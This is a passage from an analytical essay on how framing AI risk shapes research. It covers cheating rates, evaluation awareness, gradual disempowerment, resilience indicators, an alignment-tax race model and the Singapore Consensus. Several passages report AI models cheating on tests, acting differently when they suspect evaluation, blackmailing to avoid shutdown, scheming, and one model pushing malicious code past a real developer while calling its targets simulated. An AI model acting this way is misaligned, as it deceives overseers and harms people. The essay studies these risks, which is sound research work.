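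But the results are limited, because Anthropic was testing its own models and most of the experiments used its small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations that neither the tests nor the audits cover. Christiano thinks that none of the remedies proposed so far for models that cheat, lie and manipulate can be relied on yet. The two views are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues accept that their techniques alone aren't enough to ensure a model is aligned.

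When a research target is concrete enough, an AI system can do the work. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an article in a German online magazine, describes an Anthropic system in which Claude searches the literature on a type of misbehaviour, proposes a training method, tries it and keeps what works. The system improved the scores for all ten types of misbehaviour it worked on, without making the models less capable in general. But each type had its own benchmark, and the article points out that better scores on ten benchmarks don't show that the models behave well elsewhere. An automated researcher will optimise for whatever measure it is given, so this kind of work makes a bad choice of measure more harmful.

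### When the measure is wrong

A target can have all four marks and still mislead, because the measure may not track what researchers care about. For instance, a safety score might rise mostly because models have become more capable. For tests of misalignment, the most pressing version of this problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which might change how it behaves.

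Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI found that six of its models wrote down such suspicions in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions of real use it examined, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). So the models can, to some extent, distinguish tests from real use.

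In early 2026, Apollo Research ran preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misalignment. But Apollo thought the results were little evidence either way, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, and declined to give a formal assessment.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes between a model knowing it is being tested and behaving differently because of it, and argues that only the second makes a test invalid. A model could notice every test and still act as it would anywhere else, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its behavioural audits, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough to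 mean that awareness was connected to a specific choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. One might expect the opposite, that models behave better when they think someone is watching. OpenAI suggests that what a model believes a test is for may help explain the result. Presumably a model that takes a warning for part of a game has less reason to heed it. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still some help in comparing models, even though the test rates didn't match those in real use.

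A serious incident in July 2026 raised the same question. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement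 came from better training or awareness of being tested.

This makes low cheating rates harder to interpret than high ones. When a model misbehaves in a test, researchers learn something about it even if it suspected a test. They learn less when it behaves well, and how much less depends on an effect that few people have measured. Grok 4.7's 50.9% is a problem whether or not the model suspected a test, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% might reflect a model that rarely cheats or one that rarely cheats in what looks like a test. In its own summary, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that this model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. That doesn't show that awareness explains the score, and OpenAI's study is a reason not to assume it does. But Christiano also warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead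 of stopping, and a falling rate could hide that too.

The targets are still concrete. Evaluation awareness is itself a fairly concrete target, since researchers can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real work and count a large difference as failure. But it weakens the claim that researchers can see progress on testable problems, because scores can improve for years without anyone knowing how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

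### Whether the targets depend on the narrow framing

Another objection is that researchers would have had these targets anyway. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety to see what risks they addressed. They found 2,666 papers by searching two academic databases for AI terms combined with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then screened the results for relevance.

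They sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example when a system classifies badly because some training examples are mislabeled. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, and its most cited papers include work on interpretability. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", is the closest to the narrow framing. Its most cited papers are about whether an AI would accept correction and what might happen if it could modify its own code.

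Much of this research has all four marks without any mention of AI seeking power. An engineer who wants a car's vision system to recognise a dirty road sign has a system to test, an error rate, an obvious kind of failure and the skills to work on it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see such work as an extension of ordinary safety engineering, like that used for aircraft and medicine. They think tying AI safety to existential risk could put off people who would otherwise contribute.

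The review is weaker evidence about researchers' motives than it might seem. Its search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the research on AI agents described above. It concentrated on peer-reviewed papers and, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, left out most preprints, much of what AI companies produce, and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. People who hold the narrow view have tended to publish in those places. Using "robust" as a search term also brings in a lot of work on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classified papers by method and type of risk, not by whether the researchers were worried about extinction, and a researcher with that worry could easily have written a paper on noisy data without mentioning it. The review does establish that a large body of concrete safety work has practical and immediate stated aims, but not what share of all safety research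 that work represents.

Defenders of the narrow framing can also fairly reply that it led people to look for failures nobody else was looking for, such as scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. An engineer worried about dirty road signs would have no reason to invent a scenario in which a model reads an engineer's private emails and can use them to avoid being shut down, but someone who had read that almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to stay switched on would think of it quickly. The tests Kutasov and colleagues used follow that theory closely.

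It is hard to know what would have happened without the narrow framing. Developers would probably have discovered cheating anyway, because customers complain when an agent deletes their files. Blackmail to avoid a shutdown seems less likely to have come up in ordinary product testing, at least before a model had blackmailed someone in real use. On this view, the narrow framing mainly helped researchers decide which failures to look for. Once a test exists, people can use it whatever they believe about extinction. Gray Swan, for example, publishes its cheating rates alongside tests for bias and data protection.

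The same tracker has a more direct counterexample to the claim that concrete targets need the narrow framing. It measures the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These tests have the same four marks as the cheating test, but the danger is that the system will obey the wrong person, as in Nielsen's story of the doomsday cultist. That danger belongs to the broad framing, because the system needn't have any goals of its own.

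So a target can be concrete without being narrow, provided there is a particular system to test, as there is for power-seeking and weapons misuse. The four marks are harder to satisfy when every system works as intended and the harm comes from how the systems interact, or from people no longer doing things for themselves.

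## What work a broad framing calls for

Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment explains in detail how people could lose control even if every AI system worked as intended. Research on that danger can't start from a misbehaving model.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. People bring some of this about deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think more of it happens because institutions can't function without people, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

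The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all did their jobs, mostly to earn money for things they wanted. The buyer has money because other people need the buyer's work.

Governments depend on people too. They need taxes, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and keep them productive. Even a totalitarian government needs soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse orders to harm it. Culture is limited in a similar but looser way, since an ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it usually disappears with them.

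Suppose AI systems become able to do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. Companies that insist on human decision-makers lose business to companies that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people lose influence as customers and as workers who can walk out. A government that is funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. If machines do most of its policing, it also has fewer officers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the voters would risk much less than it would today.

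AI would also make some existing incentives more damaging. A media company that profits from addictive content could use it to learn much faster what each viewer can't resist.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison is suggestive but limited. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, but Norwegians still pay high taxes, so Norway hardly shows what happens when a government stops needing its citizens.

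Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another would only move the problem. If wages collapsed, for example, voters could respond by demanding that the state tax AI companies and share out the money. Citizens would then rely on the state's goodwill for their income just as the usual reasons for that goodwill were disappearing, since the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

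In the milder outcome the argument describes, people are rich and comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people's quality of life never falls below today's level.

Aligning each AI system with its user would not restore the lost dependence on people. An AI accountant that does what its employer wants has still replaced a human accountant. Perfectly obedient police robots might even be worse than unreliable ones, because the government's need for willing officers helped protect everyone else. People disagree about whether aligned AI could still help humanity solve this problem.

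The argument requires AI to outdo people at almost everything institutions need. If people remained essential to even a tenth of the work, they would keep some leverage, though it is hard to say how much. The argument also depends on incentives, which can be strong but still not strong enough to bring about the full outcome.

### Harm with nobody at fault

In the gradual disempowerment story, somebody decides to replace each worker, even if nobody intends the overall result. Critch and Russell had already described a more general problem in 2023. Their paper *TASRA* sorts risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they intended it. The first type is harm for which no one in particular is primarily responsible.

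Their real example is the flash crash of 2010, but one of their invented examples is more unsettling. Scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about a person from data that anyone can find or buy. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find jobs, and some of them start stealing to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and news of the arrests feeds back into its data.

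In this story the algorithm might well pass an accuracy test. The people it flagged really would be arrested more often, partly because it had flagged them. An evaluation of the algorithm alone could easily miss the harm, which comes from what employers and police do with the predictions.

Their story about automated companies that trade mainly with one another is a less clear example, because the companies turn out to pursue objectives that conflict with people's long-term well-being. A defender of the narrow framing could fairly call that misalignment spread over many systems.

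*TASRA* compares such harms to small amounts of lead in food. No single meal makes anyone noticeably ill, so diners can't detect the problem, but a regulator that tests food can. Critch and Russell therefore want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. They also want at least one institution to monitor how computing and communications systems interact worldwide, and to judge whether humanity could still shut down the "algorithmic economy". This would bring a lot of information together in one place, and they leave open whether it should go to the public, a government agency or some other body.

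This work calls for technical research as well as governance. Critch and Russell say that the overseers would need a new technical discipline, drawing on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. Regulators can't test AI systems for a harmful property, as they test products for lead, until someone has developed a test for it.

### From the argument to research projects

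Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest four kinds of work:

- measuring how much influence people have lost;
- limiting the influence of AI, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or taxing AI revenue;
- strengthening people's influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic processes, or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests;
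- working out how a whole civilisation of people and AI systems could stay aligned with human interests, which they call "ecosystem alignment".

They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. A rule that keeps people in charge costs money, and the more it costs, the harder companies will try to avoid it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least say. Redesigning institutions is also difficult. Direct democracy, for example, would give citizens more power over the state but leave the state more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

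Most of the work a broad framing calls for is too general to start on, but some projects are fairly specific, including indicators of human influence, studies of historical parallels and simulations of many agents. These can be checked against the four marks of a clear target: a named object, a measure, a result that would count as failure, and someone able to do the work.

Suppose a statistics office wants to track one of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. The object is clear, and economists could do the work, but measuring it is harder. If a manager approves every AI recommendation within seconds, a survey would probably record those as human decisions. No one knows what share would be alarming, because where any tipping points lie is still an open question. And if a government set a limit, companies could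 add a human signature to each decision and change nothing else. This project has two of the four marks, and perhaps part of a third.

Some other indicators have a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. But tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, so a researcher would have to separate new complexity from what was already there.

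A historical study can have all four marks even though it doesn't involve any AI. For example, a political scientist could take states that came to rely more on oil revenue and compare how much tax their citizens paid with how much political say they had. If people kept their say as the state came to depend on them less, that would count against the argument. Another possible subject is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. That case bears on the hope that people could stay influential simply by owning shares in AI companies.

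The results of the historical studies might not fully carry over to AI because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, institutions in every past case still relied on people. A historian could establish that governments listen to taxpayers less when they need them less, and still not know what happens when governments don't need them at all.

Simulations look the most like ordinary AI research, and machine-learning researchers already have the skills to run them. Researchers can put hundreds of AI agents in a shared environment and measure how quickly an idea spreads among them, or whether the group can escape an arrangement that is bad for all its members. They can decide in advance what counts as failure, such as a group that stays stuck in a bad arrangement even though every agent is following its instructions. This project also has all four marks, but a few hundred agents may not resemble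 a society closely, since agents don't raise children or pay rent. The results might also change a lot with the choice of model.

Ecosystem alignment, by contrast, has almost none of the marks. Nobody has settled what the object of study is, let alone how to measure it. In that respect it resembles the goal of giving a superintelligence good values.

Researchers may be able to study a smaller version. The definition of control that Chin and colleagues use doesn't require people to control AI systems directly. A researcher could apply it to a single town council that uses a lot of AI, and check whether the councillors can still find out what is happening in the town, change their minds about what they want, and get it done.

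### Measuring resilience

Some harm will probably occur despite efforts to prevent it, so a broad agenda also includes societal resilience. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) sorts resilience measures into resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for instance, a hospital could require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected machines while backup systems keep essential services running, restore its data from offline copies, and report the incident so that others can learn from it.

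Preparing one sector at a time may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly afterward, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls resilience measures "highly tractable", unlike slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which is technically uncertain. It proposes, for example, preparing society for the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, in case that is the only way to contain an AI system. This preparation would be just as useful against a misaligned AI as against any other kind, so resilience work fits the narrow framing too.

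Bengio and colleagues are less encouraging, finding current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but methods for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and there is little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI-related harm. Some may backfire, since attackers can also use tools that help defenders find software flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which treats resilience as a pillar of risk management, concedes that preparing for unknown incidents is difficult.

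These judgements are compatible with "highly tractable" if that means only that people know how to begin. A hospital can buy offline backups, for example, but it is much harder to find out whether they would be enough in a kind of attack that hasn't happened yet.

One way to make progress is to measure how prepared a society is before anything goes wrong. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose doing this with indicators, as disaster planners do for floods and earthquakes. Resilience can't be observed directly, so they divide it into parts and look for a measurable stand-in for each. For example, the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a code-sharing website, might stand in for the supply of cybersecurity professionals. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt the method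 to companies that deploy AI agents. The table gives examples from both versions.

| Part | What it covers | For a country | For a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm | Reliance on digital services; poor population health | How widely people use its agents; how much the agents may do without approval |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering straight after a shock | Emergency services; stocks of medicines | Ways to halt an agent and repair the damage |
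| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures to prevent or reduce harm | Security standards; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Testing by outsiders; public reports of incidents |

Gandhi and colleagues tried the country version on Australia, using public data. They found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce. But they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources were rankings, and a country can top a ranking even if every country in it is badly prepared.

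The Australian trial covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control, but left it out because the available definitions were not developed enough to support an assessment. The disagreements over what the phrase means therefore affected which risks the trial assessed.

Simons and colleagues come somewhat closer to addressing loss of control, because their indicators cover how much autonomy a company gives its agents and whether it presents them as employees. They applied 16 indicators to 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents covered resilience best where it fitted the company's product strategy, as with security products and checks on an agent's identity. They were weaker on commitments that might be expensive or embarrassing, such as a duty to shut agents down in an emergency or to compensate people they harm. The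 method captures only what Microsoft discloses, and nobody has yet checked whether companies that do well on these indicators have fewer or milder incidents.

Even a well-tested measure of resilience might be of little use for tracking gradual disempowerment. A state that used AI to detect attacks, run its emergency services and keep order in a crisis would probably recover faster from a shock. It would also need its citizens less, so its score on some indicators could rise while its people lost influence.

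### Technical limits and legal duties

The claim that a broad framing leads to governance fits the role of regulators in *TASRA* and much of the work on resilience. It fits Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* less well. Stix and colleagues wrote the playbook for policymakers and didn't limit it to misaligned AI, but much of their practical advice is about setting up individual AI systems.

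Their reasoning is that researchers haven't agreed which abilities would let an AI system cause loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Policymakers who wait for agreement may wait a long time. It is easier to decide where a system works and what it can reach, so they recommend attention to three things:

- *Deployment context* is the setting and the job together. An AI system that transcribes old military documents is much less dangerous than one that helps to choose targets, although both work for the military.
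- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities that a system has for affecting the world, such as access to email or the means to open cloud-computing accounts.
- *Permissions* are what people authorise it to do with that access. A system might be able to read posts on a social media site without being allowed to publish any.

The main rule is to give each system only the access and authority its task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. Stix and colleagues also want people to check whether a failure could cascade into connected systems. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

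These limits look a lot like AI control, which researchers developed by assuming that the model is misaligned. Removing an agent's access to a live database guards against both scheming and bugs, so an engineer doesn't have to decide which to worry about.

Stix and colleagues don't expect the limits to last. An AI system with few permissions is less useful, so companies and governments will be under pressure to grant more, and a capable enough system might talk people into granting them.

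The playbook is also weak evidence about the broadest framings, because it leaves human disempowerment out of scope. Least privilege wouldn't help much with that risk. If a ministry hands its decisions to an AI system, the system needs the authority to make them, so least privilege would allow it that authority.

The other half of the mapping also has exceptions, because concern about misaligned models has helped produce legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53, now law, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. The EU code also sets duties on loss of control, which it links to misalignment and other sources. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that scenarios of misuse and sudden takeover have motivated both technical research and governance work, including norms for testing whether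 models are misaligned.

### How far the mapping holds

Narrow framings tend to lead towards technical work and broad ones towards governance, and this tendency is stronger for remedies than for research. A company that finds a fault in its own model can retrain it, but no company can decide how much of a country's income goes to workers or how its competitors' trading agents behave. Those problems need someone with authority over many organisations, usually a government. Finding out how serious they are can still be technical work, as the simulations of many agents show.

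The number of systems involved and who can change them predict the work a risk calls for better than whether anyone thinks an AI is misaligned. Weapons misuse, though part of the broad framing, can involve a single model, so its developer can work on safeguards directly. Apollo's limits also apply to one deployment at a time. Gradual disempowerment involves many systems and institutions at once. A researcher could start experiments on groups of AI agents right away, but if the results were alarming, it would take a parliament or a regulator to do much about them.

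## Whether solving alignment would leave anything for a broad agenda

A broad agenda needs its own researchers and money only if some of the dangers it covers would remain after alignment research succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues think some would, because people could lose their influence even to AI systems that all follow instructions. Many readers doubted this. In the online comments on the paper, one sceptic and one defender argued at length and came fairly close to identifying exactly where they disagreed.

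"Solving alignment" here means that an AI system reliably does what its owner wants. Even then, the owner may want something that is bad for everyone else.

### The premise in dispute

The sceptic's argument goes roughly like this:

1. If AI systems do what their owners want, an owner who wants power can use them to get it as effectively as a misaligned system could get it for itself.
2. Keeping the systems aligned costs little, or costs a lot only once.
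3. At least some owners want to keep their power.
4. Therefore some humans will keep a good deal of power, and only misaligned AI could plausibly disempower everyone.

This doesn't require anyone to be wise or public-spirited. Shareholders and board members want to stay in control, so they will vote for arrangements that let them, and can ask an AI system to warn them about any that won't. They can let AI make nearly all the decisions, as long as they still choose how to spend the profits.

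The defender's argument has a similar shape:

1. Groups compete, and those that gain power more slowly lose out to the rest.
2. A group that makes sure its humans stay in charge is slower as a result, and goes on being slower.
3. Some groups won't take the trouble.
4. Therefore those groups win, and humans end up without control.

The defender imagines two teams of humans and AIs. The first team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second asks for the same thing, on condition that its humans are sure to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. The defender predicts that the first team will survive, but that its humans will no longer be running it.

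The sceptic asks why only one team can survive, and also objects that the second team's instructions are demanding because they require the humans to be *sure* to stay in charge. The humans could instead ask for as much power as possible, on average. An aligned AI could then copy whatever the first team's AI does and let its humans decide later what to do with the proceeds. Alignment researchers call this strategy-stealing. The main extra expense is keeping the humans alive, and feeding everyone on Earth costs only about 1% of world output. Another commenter replied that keeping everyone as comfortable as today would take closer to 100%. That is true of today's output, but the share would fall to about 1% if the economy grew a hundredfold.

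The sceptic and the defender both accept that competition is fierce and that some groups won't care about human control. They disagree about the "alignment tax", the speed or performance that developers give up to keep their AI aligned. The sceptic thinks giving it up once may be enough, while the defender expects developers to have to do so repeatedly.

### A race between two companies

The sceptic worked through an example in which two AI companies, A and B, start level just as AI begins to improve very quickly. Only the people at B care whether humans keep control of their AI systems. Governments do nothing, and whichever company gets ahead takes everything. Because of luck, B could end up anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position in that range equally likely.

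If alignment is already solved and doesn't slow B down, B wins half the time. If it isn't solved and B stops for one month to work on it, B wins only if its lead was more than a month, which covers two of the six months in the range. If the work has a 50% chance of success, B wins with its humans in control in 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 of cases. In another 1/6, B wins the race but fails to align its AI, and A wins the remaining 4/6. More generally, with a delay of *d* months (up to three) and a probability *p* that the work succeeds, B's chance of winning with its humans in control is *p* × (3 − *d*)/6.

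So the delay and the risk of failure together cut B's chance to a third of what it was. The sceptic agrees that this is bad, but denies that it is gradual disempowerment. In the sceptic's view, the danger is still misalignment, because B either failed to align its AI or lost to people who never cared about control.

In the same example, B wins the race half the time if it doesn't stop, so taking the month is better for B only if a rushed system has less than a 1/3 chance of being aligned.

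Better alignment research could improve B's chances by raising the probability of success from 50% to 75%, which would give B 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4. A law that made A stop for a month as well could achieve the same gain by restoring B's even odds in the race, which would give it 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Even on the sceptic's assumptions, a fairly modest rule could do as much as a large research advance, though it would have to bind a company whose staff see no need for it.

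### Paying once or paying for ever

B's chance falls much further if it has to stop for a month with every new generation of AI. A second delay before the race ends reduces that chance from 1/6 to 1/12, and a third reduces it to zero, because B was never more than three months ahead. If larger leads were possible, B would keep a small chance after the third delay, but each delay would still reduce it.

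B does better if both companies can survive, but how much better depends on the same dispute. Suppose B's alignment work succeeds, the companies start with equal resources, and each company's resources double with every year of uninterrupted work. The table shows B's share of their combined resources.

| Time B gives up for alignment | B's share after 10 years | B's share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
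| None | 50% | 50% |
| One month, once | 49% | 49% |
| One month in the first year, half as much in the second, and so on | 47% | 47% |
| One month every year | 36% | 5% |

A single delay leaves B permanently a month behind, which hardly matters unless the race is winner-takes-all. But a delay every year lowers B's growth rate, so B's share eventually shrinks towards nothing, even though its AI is perfectly aligned and A never attacks it. The defender's conclusion can therefore hold without a winner-takes-all race, but only if the delays keep recurring and don't shrink quickly.

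Nobody has measured whether solving alignment would leave anything for a broad agenda. The argument that alignment would be a one-off burden is that aligned AI systems can help align their successors. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from what its author calls a couple of days' reading and thinking, describes a scenario in which millions of superintelligent systems work on the problem for years at more than 100 times human speed. If they start out aligned enough to make some progress, each generation does better work on aligning the next. That would resemble the table's third row. If they start out badly misaligned, they may sabotage the work, and the danger is again the one in the narrow framing.

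One of the defender's two replies is that an aligned AI system might truthfully tell its owners that it can build a successor that will keep them competitive but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Owners who would otherwise lose might well agree. If they took the same gamble seven times, with independent odds and no way to undo a failure, the chance that every successor was aligned would be less than half.

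The other reply is that a company may have an aligned system without knowing it, and checking well could be very expensive. A competitor that releases its system because it seems fine will get ahead. This reply is harder to dismiss because the expense arises even if every system turns out to be aligned. But AI might also make checking much cheaper, so the expense may not last.

Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the defender and calls the period after alignment is solved "Phase 2". Zvi also states a premise that Kulveit and colleagues leave implicit, that people will increasingly set up AI systems to run themselves because systems that wait for human direction are less efficient. The sceptic could accept much of this, since an owner can leave a system alone for years and still collect the profits. Zvi answers that many people will deliberately create AI systems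 that no owner controls. Whether those systems would outgrow the owned ones again depends on how much ownership costs, and for how long.

### Owners who stop wanting control

The sceptic's third premise, that some owners want to keep their power, looks safer than the second, but it can also be challenged. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly sceptical of the paper, yet it includes a fairly detailed story in which people stop caring.

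In this story, about 20 companies build the most advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned with their users. Customers like AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies sell more of it. People come to believe that it's fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own projects, partly because this belief justifies what people are already doing. Those who disagree start fewer AI companies, and their share of the economy shrinks.

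The systems in this story are misaligned, since they work against their users' real interests. But the story still counts against the claim that alignment research would be enough. Its researchers may already know how to make truthful AI, and most customers don't want it. Changing that would take consumer law or public education rather than lab research.

The notes give one person's guess that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. They argue that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do, governments can tax them. They add that only a few dozen people lead the dominant countries and AI companies, so these leaders should find it easier to coordinate than billions of people would.

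Defenders of the paper doubt that formal power would keep its force. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, for instance, but the king has very little say in how much they collect or how it is spent. This example doesn't fit gradual disempowerment very well, because England's kings lost much of their power through violence. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. A closer match would be rulers who handed over their powers because it was convenient.

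### When only some people keep power

Even if the sceptic is right about all of this, it follows only that *some* humans keep power. Suppose an investor can choose between two firms that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays $5,000 to a human worker and $5,000 for five AI workers. The other spends all $10,000 on ten AI workers. The investor chooses the second firm and owns it, so a human is still in control, but the worker has lost a job and the bargaining power that came with it.

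The sceptic accepts this and says most people shouldn't find the argument reassuring. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that power could end up with a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. The essay *The Intelligence Curse* makes this its main warning, describing the disempowerment of "the vast majority of humanity" while powerful actors follow their incentives.

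How much most people would lose depends on how much control they have now. In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), Davidmanheim complains that discussions of disempowerment rarely define that current level of control. Someone who thinks ordinary voters already have little influence will see a smaller loss than someone who thinks they have a lot.

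Estimates can also look further apart than they are because some cover the disempowerment of everyone and others the disempowerment of most people. One participant in the debate put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at about 40%, compared with about 10% for a takeover by scheming AI after precautions. Someone with these estimates could still think that everyone is unlikely to be disempowered without misalignment, because the 40% includes futures in which a few people rule the rest.

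One proposed remedy is to give everybody an AI representative. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* suggests that these representatives could invest people's savings, warn voters if they were about to lose control of their democracy, and otherwise pursue each person's interests. To enable this, the post proposes requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that those firms could compete to offer the most loyal version. Safeguards against weapons misuse would stay in place.

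In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) thinks giving individuals their own AI representatives would help only at the margin, because states and corporations pursue goals too. Kulveit supposes, for illustration, that individuals have 60% of the agency in the world, and corporations and states have 20% each. If AI doubled individuals' agency but multiplied that of corporations and states by ten, individuals' share would fall to about 23%. With equal multipliers they would keep their 60%, so the proposal depends heavily on whether ordinary people get AI as good as a government's. A commenter on the proposal adds that a worker replaced by robots may have nothing left to bargain with, and that a loyal adviser can't change this.

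### How to divide the effort

For someone who worries only about all humans losing control and expects a one-off alignment tax, most of the effort should go to alignment. *The best approaches* takes a similar position. It recommends its remedies to people with the broad worry, but its author focuses on misalignment, which he or she considers the more likely way for all humans to lose power. Governance would still matter for a while, because careful developers need time to do the extra alignment work.

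If the tax recurs, alignment research is still valuable. Cutting B's yearly delay from a month to a week would leave it with about 34% after 50 years instead of 5%. But B would keep falling further behind until the delay shrank to almost nothing or somebody made A accept it too. The broad agenda would need rules that bind every serious competitor, including those in other countries, for as long as the delay recurred.

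The size of the alignment tax matters much less to someone who worries about *most* people losing power, because that problem would remain even if alignment were perfect and had no tax. Work on that problem would address who gets good AI, who owns it and whether voters can still remove a government. Alignment researchers have no special advantage at most of this work.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work on a broad agenda until later, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it, and they will have better AI to help. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. This argument is reasonable for total disempowerment, provided people notice in time, but much weaker for concentrated power, since the people best able to reverse it would be the ones who had gained from it.

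## What published priorities and budgets show about framing

Every year, funders and expert committees set research priorities and budgets, even though philosophers haven't agreed on whether broad work should come later. If framing affects research, those priorities and budgets should change when people describe the risk differently, and not only after other events such as a scandal or a windfall.

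### Two editions of one agenda

The Singapore Consensus is a list of technical research priorities that more than 100 people from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society drew up at a conference in April 2025 and revised at another in May 2026. All eight members of the committee that planned the first edition were among the 14 people who steered the second.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorted the research into three areas and gave societal resilience a single paragraph at the end of the third. A year later, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience a separate area.

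| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Societal resilience | One paragraph under control | Monitoring the AI ecosystem; responding to incidents; infrastructure and institutions for AI agents |
| Routes to loss of control | People cede control, or AI systems undermine it | The same two, plus deliberate release of autonomous agents and gradual change across society |
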